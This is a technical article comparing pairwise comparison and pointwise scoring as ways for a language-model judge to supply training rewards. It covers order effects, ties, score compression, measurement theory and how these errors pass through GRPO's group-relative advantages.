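# Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring as ways of getting rewards from a model judge

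## What a model judge is asked, and how its answer becomes a reward

Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring are two ways of getting a reward from a model judge, a language model or reward model that assesses another model's answers. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, also called absolute scoring or single-answer scoring, it scores a single answer. Developers use both protocols to evaluate finished models and to train new ones. Errors do more harm in training, because training pushes the policy (the model being trained) towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

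### Where no program can check the answer

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more probable. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can assign the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or running tests. But a request for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii has no known solution. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) included that request among the 80 in MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, and found it extremely hard to devise a rule-based program that could mark the answers. Older automatic measures, which count the overlap between an answer and a reference text, did not work either.

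Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people to tell good text from bad, usually tens of thousands of times, which is slow and expensive. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a language model make some of these judgments. The model decided which of two answers was less harmful according to a short list of written principles, and its decisions were used to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic. This method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The following year, Zheng and colleagues gave the practice of using a model to evaluate answers its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and published the first systematic study of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a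 model does. In that framing, what matters is how closely the model's probability matches the person's and how the difference affects the policy.

### One prompt through both protocols

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan with a list of seven points. Both lists cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-3.5 adds dress code and a few phrases of Japanese, and Vicuna adds formal meetings and indirect communication.

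For a pairwise comparison, the judge, GPT-4, receives a prompt containing instructions, the question and both answers, labelled A and B. The instructions tell it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence its judgment. GPT-4 must write a short explanation and then choose A, B, or C for a tie. In one example, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed. It cited dress code and language when the GPT-3.5 answer came first, and forms of address and eye contact when the Vicuna answer did.

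A verdict that changes when the two answers swap places is called a verdict flip, and the influence of position that causes it is called an order effect. The explanations in this case look sound, because the topics each one cites are in the favoured answer and missing from the other. Someone who ran the comparison only once would have had no reason to doubt the result.

In pointwise scoring, GPT-4 receives the question and a single answer, considers the same six qualities, writes a short explanation and gives a rating from 1 to 10. It rates the other answer in a separate call, without seeing the first answer or its rating, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. However, both answers can receive the same rating, such as 8, and the ratings then don't show any difference between them.

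These two default prompts differ in the number of answers, and the scoring prompt also lacks the warning about length. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used two prompts that match more closely. Under both, the judge must put precise execution of the user's instruction first and treat an answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The judge gives an integer from 0 to 9 under one prompt and "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" under the other, with no ties allowed. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, let their judges declare a tie, and one of their tests measures only whether an answer follows a set of formatting instructions. Pairwise experiments therefore differ in whether the judge must pick a winner, which is worth checking before comparing their results.

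### What the judge returns

The plainest output is an **integer score**: the judge writes 7. But a language model carries more information than it prints. Before it writes the score, it assigns a probability to every token (word, word fragment or digit) that could come next. An **expected score** uses those probabilities:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x runs over the permitted scores, and p(x) is the judge's probability for x, rescaled so that the probabilities of all permitted scores add up to 1. Suppose the judge assigns one answer probabilities of 0.1 for a 6, 0.6 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8, and assigns another answer 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same scores. The most probable integer is 7 for both answers, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8.

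Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, computed such a score on a 1–10 scale and then mapped it to the range −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues computed the same sum on their 0–9 scale to get a reward that separates answers more finely. The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial model offers, so Tripathi and colleagues used only open models as judges.

A pairwise judge can return a **hard verdict**, which names a winner (or a tie, if the prompt allows one). A **graded verdict** also indicates how much better the winner is. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, gives its judge five labels, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with a tie in the middle.

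The **preference probability** is the pairwise counterpart of the expected score. Lee and colleagues prompted their judge to answer "1" or "2" and converted the probabilities of those two tokens into a split such as 0.6 to 0.4. They did this for each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If an answer gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.4 when shown second, the average is 0.6. The judge's preference reversed with the order, but the label is the same as if the answer had received 0.6 both times.

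Preference probabilities are most informative when the judge answers straight away. If it writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning tends to determine the answer, so the final token gets a probability close to 0 or 1 even when the margin is narrow. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which improved their results. When the judge wrote no reasoning, they found that the raw probabilities worked much better as training labels than 0s and 1s. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the same collapse in *RRC* and cite it as an argument against using such probabilities as rewards.

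Judges that read two answers can differ in the form of their output. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one judge to read two answers and score each, with the higher score winning, and another to give two scores and then a separate verdict. Both count as pairwise comparison because the judge sees both answers before it scores either.

### Comparisons in, scores out

Many judges need training of their own, and the labels for that training are usually comparisons. The classic product is a scalar reward model: a language model whose last layer returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Nobody tells it what the number should be. The training data say only that one answer, y₊, beat another, y₋. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two by assuming that

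P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and training then minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

averaged over the pairs. If the two answers get equal scores, the model's probability for the recorded preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner is 2 points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the gap enters the formula. Add 100 to both scores and the loss stays where it was, so the training pins down how two answers to a prompt stand to each other and leaves their common level free.

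Once trained, the scalar model reads one answer at a time. It never sees a rival, and in use it is a pointwise judge, even though every label it learned from was a comparison. A generative judge works by writing text. In the pairwise protocol it has both answers in front of it and can discuss their differences before naming a winner. (It can also score single answers, as GPT-4 does in MT-Bench.)

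How the labels are collected and how the judge scores answers during training are therefore separate choices, though accounts of RLAIF often blur them. In Constitutional AI, a model produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a scalar preference model on the mixture, and that model then scored the policy's answers one at a time. The method is comparison-based in its labels, but nothing compares two answers during reinforcement learning. An order effect can reach the policy only through the labels, so a developer can work on it there before the policy's training starts.

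Lee and colleagues ran a similar pipeline and a shorter one, direct-RLAIF, which has no comparison labels or reward model. Instead, an off-the-shelf language model gives each answer an expected score while the policy trains. They wanted to avoid staleness, which arises because a reward model is trained on the early policy's answers and becomes less suited to scoring new ones as the policy changes.

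Whitehouse and colleagues took a third approach, using pairwise labels to train a generative judge that gives scores. They had the judge rate each answer in a pair separately, from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when it gave the better answer the higher score. They point out that preference rankings are much easier to collect than trustworthy scores.

### Groups of answers and the advantage formula

Much current training with judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. A reward of 7 means little until one knows what to expect. The older standard algorithm, PPO, learns what to expect by training a second model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers (64 in DeepSeekMath, 8 in the runs of Liu and colleagues), the judge supplies a reward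 for each, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The group-relative advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When the rewards come from one score per answer, every token of the answer gets the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more probable and a negative value makes them less so. Four answers with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training objectives, therefore divides by the standard deviation or by a small positive constant, whichever is larger.

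Scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would have produced the same four advantages. Within a group, the advantages depend on the spacing of the scores, not their level, so the algorithm compares the responses even though a pointwise judge scores each one separately. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this comparison is well suited to reward models trained on comparisons. The formula also rescales any errors in the rewards, with different results for ties, closely bunched scores and order effects.

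A pairwise verdict can't be used in the formula directly, because it covers two answers and the formula needs a number for each. One solution is to compare each of the policy's answers with an anchor, or reference answer. In the practice that Wang and colleagues describe, the policy generates the anchor by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the reward for a sampled answer is the judge's probability that it beats the anchor.

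The alternative is to compare the answers in a group with each other. The win-rate reward of Liu and colleagues is the share of the other answers that an answer beats, so an answer that wins two of its three comparisons gets 0.67. If each pair has exactly one winner, the average over the group is always one half, regardless of the answers' quality. The paper gives this constant as zero, which is true only after GRPO has subtracted the mean. Because the average reward cannot show whether the policy is improving, Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

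Comparing every pair of answers in a group also takes more calls to the judge than scoring each answer separately. Eight answers need eight pointwise calls, but they form 28 pairs, which need 56 calls if the judge compares each pair in both orders. The verdicts may not give a consistent ranking, since a judge can prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Wang and colleagues ask the judge about each pair several times and, where the preferences form a cycle, discard the verdicts with the least support.

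### Known weaknesses of each protocol

| Protocol | Weakness | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Order effect | The verdict depends on which answer comes first. |
| Pairwise comparison | Distractor features | A feature irrelevant to the criterion, such as a confident tone, tips the balance between similar answers. |
| Pairwise comparison | Circular verdicts | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits. |
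| Pairwise comparison | Cost | The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. |
| Pointwise scoring | Ties | Two answers of different quality get the same score. |
| Pointwise scoring | Score compression | Scores crowd into a small part of the available range. |
| Pointwise scoring | Scale drift | The same score means different things for different prompts, instructions, judge versions or stages of training. |

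## When comparing should beat scoring, according to measurement theory

The choice between rating and comparing is much older than language models. Psychologists and statisticians have studied it with job candidates, photographs and conference papers, and have worked out when each method measures better. The answer depends on noise levels and biases that a developer would have to measure for each judge.

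### A model of the two measurements

Suppose answer i to a prompt has a true quality qᵢ, which nobody observes directly. A simple model of its score is

sᵢ = qᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here b is an offset shared by all answers to the prompt (the judge may score poems generously and proofs strictly). The noise eᵢ has variance σₛ² and is independent from one answer to the next. When the judge sees answers i and j together, with i first, it forms a margin

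mᵢⱼ = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + o + Σₖ wₖ(fᵢₖ − fⱼₖ) + uᵢⱼ

and a hard verdict names i if the margin is positive. The order term o is positive for a judge that leans towards the first answer. Each fᵢₖ is the amount of distractor feature k (length, for instance) in answer i, and wₖ is the weight that the judge gives it. The comparison has its own noise, uᵢⱼ, with variance σ_c².

The offset b cancels out of the margin because it applies equally to both answers, so a pairwise judge doesn't need a definition of a 7, as a scoring judge does. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the scoring prompt had to define a scale anchored on the whole population of replies. It also had to discourage middling ratings, which otherwise clustered between 5 and 7.

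But subtracting one score from another removes the offset too:

sᵢ − sⱼ = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

GRPO does much the same when it subtracts the group mean. The offset therefore counts against scoring only when somebody sets scores from different prompts or different judges side by side. Within one prompt, what matters is the noise. The difference between two scores contains two independent errors, so its variance is 2σₛ². Leaving order and distractors aside, a comparison estimates the quality difference better when

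σ_c² < 2σₛ²

A comparison can thus be noisier than a single score and still win. Take two answers whose true qualities differ by 1, and a scoring judge with σₛ = 1. Its scores put the better answer ahead with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A comparison with σ_c = 1 gets the pair right 84 per cent of the time. Now add an order term of 0.5. The comparison is right 93 per cent of the time when the better answer comes first and 69 per cent when it comes second, for an average of 81 per cent, which is still ahead. With an order term of 1.5 the average drops to 65 per cent, and scoring wins. (A developer who runs both orders and subtracts one margin from the other removes o, at the price of a second call.)

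If the judge makes similar mistakes about both answers, say by overrating two answers that repeat the same false claim, part of the scoring error cancels as well. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the comparison's variance has to be below 2σₛ²(1 − ρ). The threshold also depends on the number of calls. Scoring a pair takes two calls, and two comparison calls would halve the comparison's variance, so for a single pair with equal numbers of calls the threshold rises to 4σₛ². In a group of G answers, each score is used in every pair that includes its answer. If the judge compares all pairs equally often and the scoring judge gets the same total number of calls, the threshold is 2σₛ² · G/(G − 1), or about 2.3σₛ² for eight answers. This holds only for a judge that returns the margin itself, and repeated calls average out only the errors that vary from call to call.

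The model descends from the law of comparative judgment, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In Thurstone's account, each item evokes a value on an internal scale, scattered normally around the item's mean, and the person picks the item with the higher value. In the simplest version, known as Case V, the values all have the same variance σ² and are uncorrelated, so that

P(i beats j) = Φ((qᵢ − qⱼ) / (σ√2))

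The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

Taken literally, Case V gives comparison no advantage over scoring. Its noise variance is 2σ², the break-even value, because the person in effect scores each answer privately and subtracts one score from the other, then discards the size of the difference. Comparison can beat scoring only if a judge who sees both answers does something it can't do with one, such as finding the line where two proofs diverge.

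Thurstone's law also rules out stable cycles. If each answer has a single fixed quality value, a judge that usually prefers A to B and B to C must usually prefer A to C. Constant distractor weights don't change this, since they only raise or lower each answer's total. A judge that keeps returning the same cycle must be weighing features differently from pair to pair, so no set of single scores for the answers can reproduce its preferences.

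### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison does not measure absolute quality, because the margin depends only on the difference in quality between the two answers. It picks a winner whether both answers are useless or both are excellent, so a developer who wants to know whether an answer meets a minimum standard needs another method.

A hard verdict also carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. An integer score from 0 to 9 can carry up to 3.3 bits, although a judge that only ever writes 6, 7 or 8 conveys at most 1.6. A binary verdict doesn't show the size of the gap between two conversations, which varied widely by judge in *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark in which judges must tell good conversations from flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher on average, while the three weakest judges separated them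 by less than 1 point.

Repeating the comparison can recover the size of a difference, but only because the judge is noisy. If the judge picks A 76 per cent of the time, inverting Φ gives the underlying gap. A noiseless judge would pick A every time, whether A was slightly or vastly better. An ordinary judge has a similar problem once the gap exceeds about three standard deviations of its noise, because it then picks the better answer close to 100 per cent of the time, however large the gap.

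These lost magnitudes may matter for training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that models trained on cardinal human feedback, which records how much better an answer is, were more preferable and did better on preference benchmarks.

Scoring can also lose information, because a coarse scale forces the judge to round. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 3,662 pairs had tied scores even though the reference measure rated one answer higher. Pairwise comparison produced a winner in 97.9 per cent of these pairs and reached 78.5 per cent accuracy. Much of the scoring error there came from the output scale, so a finer scale might have recovered some of the same information.

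### Theorems about ratings and comparisons

Sorting scores produces comparisons, and by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about the thing measured. As Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, this makes scores at least as good as comparisons only if the comparisons derived from scores are as noisy as those people make directly. They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either a scoring or a comparing version of the same questions. The tasks included estimating the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs and the distances between American cities. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors.

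In the later version of the analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), direct comparison had lower error than scoring in six of the seven tasks. The gap was large for circles (6 per cent for comparison against 17 for scoring) and small for counting spelling mistakes (40 against 42). Scoring had slightly lower error for advertising taglines, but taglines have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. The size of the advantage in accuracy is less certain than its direction. For city distances, the error for direct comparison is 17 per cent in both versions, but the error for scoring is 46 per cent in the 2014 version and 20 per cent in the 2015 version.

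People, then, don't seem to compare by scoring twice and subtracting. Shah and colleagues went on to ask how much lower the noise must be to make up for the lost information. Suppose one has n measurements to spend on d items. Under their scoring model, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error per item is

dσₛ² / n

Under Thurstone's model with hard verdicts, the error from pairwise comparison is a constant times dσ_c²/n, where d is the number of items and n is the amount of data. The constant depends on how far apart the items' qualities can be relative to the noise. The error from pointwise scoring depends on d and n in the same way, so which method is better depends only on the noise and the range of qualities.

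The theorem assumes normal noise, even coverage of items or pairs, a large n and a known bound on the qualities. It leaves out order effects, which would hurt comparison, and shared offsets, which would hurt scoring. The bigger limitation is that the theorem only places its constant between two bounds, and even in the most favourable case the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. The theorem therefore shows what the choice depends on, but not where the break-even point is. Shah and colleagues sensibly advise measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers.

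They also pooled the answers of five workers at a time on three tasks. Comparison gave a smaller squared error than scoring for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and for the pitch of piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scoring had a slightly smaller error for spelling mistakes, where the two methods had been about equally noisy.

For a model judge, *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which presents a framework for aligning language models, fitted Thurstone's model and reported 4.5 times less noise in comparisons than in ranking by absolute scores, which would easily clear the threshold. However, the ratio uses only pairs one quality point apart, on which the judge was right 55.1 per cent of the time. If the noise were constant, accuracy should have been about 69 per cent for pairs four points apart, but it was only 56.2 per cent. Although only 53 pairs were four points apart, the mismatch is a reason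 not to rely on a single noise figure.

Scores can also be wrong in a systematic way, when raters use the scale differently. Many researchers have concluded that the only usable information in such ratings is their order. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved otherwise. In their basic case there are two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scale can be any strictly increasing function of true quality, even one that an adversary has chosen. Nobody has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to toss a coin. A method that uses the scores can do better by naming the higher-scored item with probability

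(1 + w(g)) / 2

where g is the gap between the two scores and w is an increasing function such as g/(1 + g).

For example, suppose the items are worth 0.2 and 0.8, and the second reviewer adds 1 to every score. If this generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.2 and 1.8, and the rule picks correctly with probability 0.81. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.2, and the rule picks correctly with probability 0.36. The average is 0.58, whereas always picking the higher score would be right exactly half the time. The gap is wider when the generous reviewer gets the better item, so a wider gap is stronger evidence that the item with the higher score is better.

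The rule must be random, because Wang and Shah also proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee an improvement on the coin toss in this case. But if both reviewers were accurate, the same rule would choose correctly only 69 per cent of the time, whereas taking the higher score would always be correct. The result shows that scores can contain useful information that their ranking leaves out. It doesn't show that scoring beats comparing, since a pairwise judge looks at both items, which neither reviewer here could do. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may contradict the rankings they would give.

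*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting closer to the use of rewards in training, where a learner must use a fixed set of past feedback to choose the best action in each situation. Ratings preserve the order of the true rewards on average but may distort the gaps between them. In the paper's main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.01 and 0.04, and the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03.

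Because of this, even when the data cover every action evenly, the learner's loss in some problems shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. If the data cover only the actions that matter most, a standard cautious algorithm can keep making serious mistakes however much data it gets. With comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model on the true rewards, the loss shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data.

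But that result gives comparisons the undistorted rewards and ratings the distorted ones. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both, the advantage disappeared. For two actions in a single situation, the numbers of samples needed to find the better one satisfy

n_rate / n_pref < 0.25σ²

where σ² bounds the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever σ² is 4 or less, which allows for very noisy ratings, given that the rewards lie between 0 and 1. This second result is somewhat hard on comparisons. On that scale the Bradley-Terry formula makes even the best possible action beat the worst only 73 per cent of the time, so the comparisons are noisy by construction.

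Ji and colleagues conclude that human comparisons are probably less biased than human ratings, because methods based on comparisons have worked so well in practice. This is plausible for people but may not hold for a model judge, whose comparisons may depend on the order in which the responses appear, an effect their analysis leaves out.

### Judging options together and apart

The score equation above has no distractor term, which makes scoring look better than it is. A scoring judge can also reward length or confidence, with its own weights vₖ, and the difference between two scores then includes vₖ(fᵢₖ − fⱼₖ). Which protocol is more distractible depends on how large vₖ and wₖ are relative to the weight each protocol gives to real quality. Psychologists have found that people weight features differently when they can see a second option.

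*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many cases in which people's preferences reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately. In one study, students said what salary they would offer two candidates for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in a special language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800, and those who saw the one with higher grades offered $32,700.

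*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposes as an explanation that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Students know what a grade of 4.9 means but have no idea whether 70 programs is a lot, so in separate evaluation they judge by the grade. When they see 70 next to 10, they also take experience into account.

Hsee and colleagues describe a direct test with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 per cent distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 per cent. People who saw both would pay more for the player with less distortion ($228 against $204), while people who saw only one would pay more for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212). When the experimenter told other participants that distortion in most players runs from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent, they would pay more for the player with less distortion in both conditions.

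In a related experiment, students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on the result of an unfamiliar exam. Without information about the exam's range, their average ratings rose only from 5.13 for a result of 1,100 to 5.84 for 1,400, which looks a lot like score compression. When the students knew that these were the worst and best possible results, the average ratings ran from 3.04 to 8.30. If model judges behave similarly, describing very poor and very good answers in a scoring prompt could give the judge some of the information it would get from a second answer in a comparison.

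So far this favours comparison, and one case in the review suggests that it also helps judges look past distractors. In the "Dr. Fox" studies, students rated expressive lecturers who covered little above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The psychologist Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness in isolation but lack a frame of reference for coverage, and predicted that comparing lectures directly would make the differences in content apparent. A confident, empty answer might fool a scoring judge in the same way.

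Hsee and colleagues also use a hypothetical example to explain how comparison can mislead. A shop sells two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one handsome and the other ugly but with slightly less distortion. Side by side, the difference in sound is noticeable, and many customers buy the ugly pair. At home, with nothing to compare the speakers with, they can't hear the benefit but see the ugly speakers every day. Comparison adds weight to whatever is hard to judge alone, whether or not it is important, and the same mechanism helped the experienced programmer. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the findings leave open whether either mode of evaluation is reliable.

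The hypothesis suggests that whether a model judge does better by comparing than by scoring depends on the distractor. Comparison should help when the substance is hard to judge alone and the distractor is easy, as with the slick lecturer, but hurt when the distractor is the attribute that only a contrast reveals. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, found both effects with the same judges. Their separate scores were not consistently higher for richer content, but in direct comparisons they chose the richer version 57 to 85 per cent of the time. One of them also chose the louder of two recordings 59 per cent of the time, although its separate scores for the two did not differ.

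## How ties, compressed scores and order effects pass through group-relative training

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes some of a judge's errors and amplifies others. A judge's accuracy on single answers or single pairs therefore isn't enough to predict how well it will train a policy.

### One group under both protocols

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 6.1, 6.3, 6.4 and 7.0. One judge scores them in whole points, with no error except rounding. Another compares all six pairs and always picks the better answer, and each answer's reward is its win rate. The table compares the resulting advantages with those the exact qualities would give.

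| True quality | Advantage from exact quality | Whole-point score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | −1.04 | 6 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 6.3 | −0.45 | 6 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 6.4 | −0.15 | 6 | −0.58 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| 7.0 | +1.64 | 7 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.34 |

Rounding gives the three weaker answers the same score, so the update makes them all less probable to the same degree. The win rates rank all four answers correctly but don't reflect the size of the quality differences between them. An increase from 6.3 to 6.4 raises the reward as much as an increase from 6.4 to 7.0, and the third answer gets a positive advantage although its quality is slightly below the group's average. In this group, the rounded scores correlate slightly better with the exact advantages than the win rates do (0.95 against 0.93), even though the comparisons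 contain no mistakes.

That result depends on which side of a rounding boundary each quality falls. Qualities of 6.1, 6.3, 6.4 and 6.49 all round to 6, so every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update. Qualities of 6.47, 6.48, 6.49 and 6.51 round to 6, 6, 6 and 7, so the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73 for a lead of 0.02. The pairwise win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in both cases.

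Wang and colleagues argue that gaps between rewards should be proportional to gaps in quality. They prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, like adding a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. They also argue that win counts reflect the size of the gaps in quality, because a much better answer beats more competitors. But with error-free verdicts, the difference between two answers' win counts depends on how many of the group's answers rank between them, which needn't match the gap in quality. Win counts would reflect some of that gap only if the verdicts were noisy and repeated.

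Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring hardly differ in a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between two rewards. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards are 7.01 and 7.00 or a win and a loss.

### Ties, narrow ranges and enlarged noise

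Ties are common when a judge prints its score. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges assessed the same 15,406 answers in several formats, with about four answers to each prompt. On a scale of 1 to 5, two or more answers shared the top score in 60 to 66 per cent of prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the figure was still 40 to 47 per cent, because the judges mostly used multiples of five. These answers came from several models. Answers in a GRPO group come from a single policy, so they are probably more alike and may tie more often.

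Expected scores remove nearly all exact ties. But suppose four equally good answers get expected scores of 6.99, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02, which differ only through noise. The standard deviation is 0.011, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The error-free comparisons gave the same advantages to four answers that really differed.

Li and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the general case. If the reward is the sum of an answer's true utility f and independent noise with variance τ², the share of the reward variance that comes from noise is about

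τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

where Var(f) is the variance of the true utilities in the group. Normalised advantages have a mean square of 1 in every group with any variation. A group of near-identical answers therefore carries as much weight in the update as a group with large differences in quality.

Score compression causes harm in the same way. Suppose a judge moves every score to a quarter of its distance from 7, so that the four original answers get 6.775, 6.825, 6.85 and 7.0. If these are exact expected scores, the advantages don't change, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the compression. If the scores also have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, compression raises the noise's share of the variance from 8 to 59 per cent. If the judge rounds to whole points, all four answers get a 7.

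Some judges compress scores unevenly, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can't undo that. Wang and colleagues trained a judge to reason about one answer and then label its quality, and used the probability of the positive label as the score. This score was below 0.1 for 42.3 per cent of answers and above 0.9 for 46.0 per cent. Two good answers of different quality can both score near 1, and the small difference between them may reflect the wording of the judge's reasoning more than the quality of the answers.

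Noise can reverse the direction in which an answer's probability moves, while the division affects only how much a noisy group counts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) reports how often the advantage has the right sign for an answer whose quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean. With eight answers and independent, normally distributed errors, the sign is right about 86 per cent of the time if the noise is as large as the spread in quality, and about 70 per cent if it is twice as large.

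One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. When Li and colleagues did this while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a scalar reward model, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. On mathematical problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference, as their account predicts. The open-ended result fits the arithmetic, but it comes from one ablation with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

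Pairwise comparison can enlarge noise even before rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. A judge that must name a winner between two equally good answers gives one of them a full win. If the group has an even number of answers and the judge sees each pair once, the win rates can never all be equal. For example, four answers share six wins, and an equal split would require one and a half wins each. If the judge picks winners at random, there is a 3 in 8 chance that four equally good answers end up fully ranked, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins and advantages from +1.34 to −1.34.

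A tie option helps only if the judge uses it. Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare 4,000 answers with exact copies of themselves. Two judges declared a tie 95.8 and 99.6 per cent of the time, but the third did so only 42.3 per cent of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the enlargement of tiny score gaps an "illusory advantage" and propose win rates to fix it. This can work only when the judge does better than guessing on close answers.

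### When an order bias cancels

An order effect can be the same for every answer in a group, and then GRPO removes it. Take a judge that returns the margin by which answer i beats an anchor of quality qₐ, and let the policy's answer always come first. With o as the judge's bias towards the first answer, the reward is

rᵢ = qᵢ − qₐ + o

Both qₐ and o are constant within the group, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The advantages therefore match those computed from the true qualities, however large the bias is. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for fixing the order for each prompt when training its language model Beam.

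If the order varies from answer to answer, the bias becomes noise. Let o be 0.5, and suppose the answers of quality 6.1 and 6.4 come first in their comparisons while the other two come second. The first two gain half a point each, and the others lose half a point each. The advantages, from the weakest answer to the strongest, are +0.37, −1.61, +1.12 and +0.12, so the answer of quality 6.4 gets nine times the advantage of the best one. Over many prompts, random orders favour no particular kind of answer, but they add o² to the noise variance of every reward. Wang and colleagues randomise the order in each comparison and use eight anchors, which averages out some of this noise.

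When the judge compares all the pairs in a group, one answer in each pair has to come first, so no single order treats every answer alike. Gondara and colleagues tested the effect of working down the list in order, which always puts the first answer in the first position and the last answer in the second. With four answers, each should win about 25 per cent of the time if position has no influence. One judge chose the last answer on the list in 44.6 per cent of cases, and another chose the first in 67.5 per cent.

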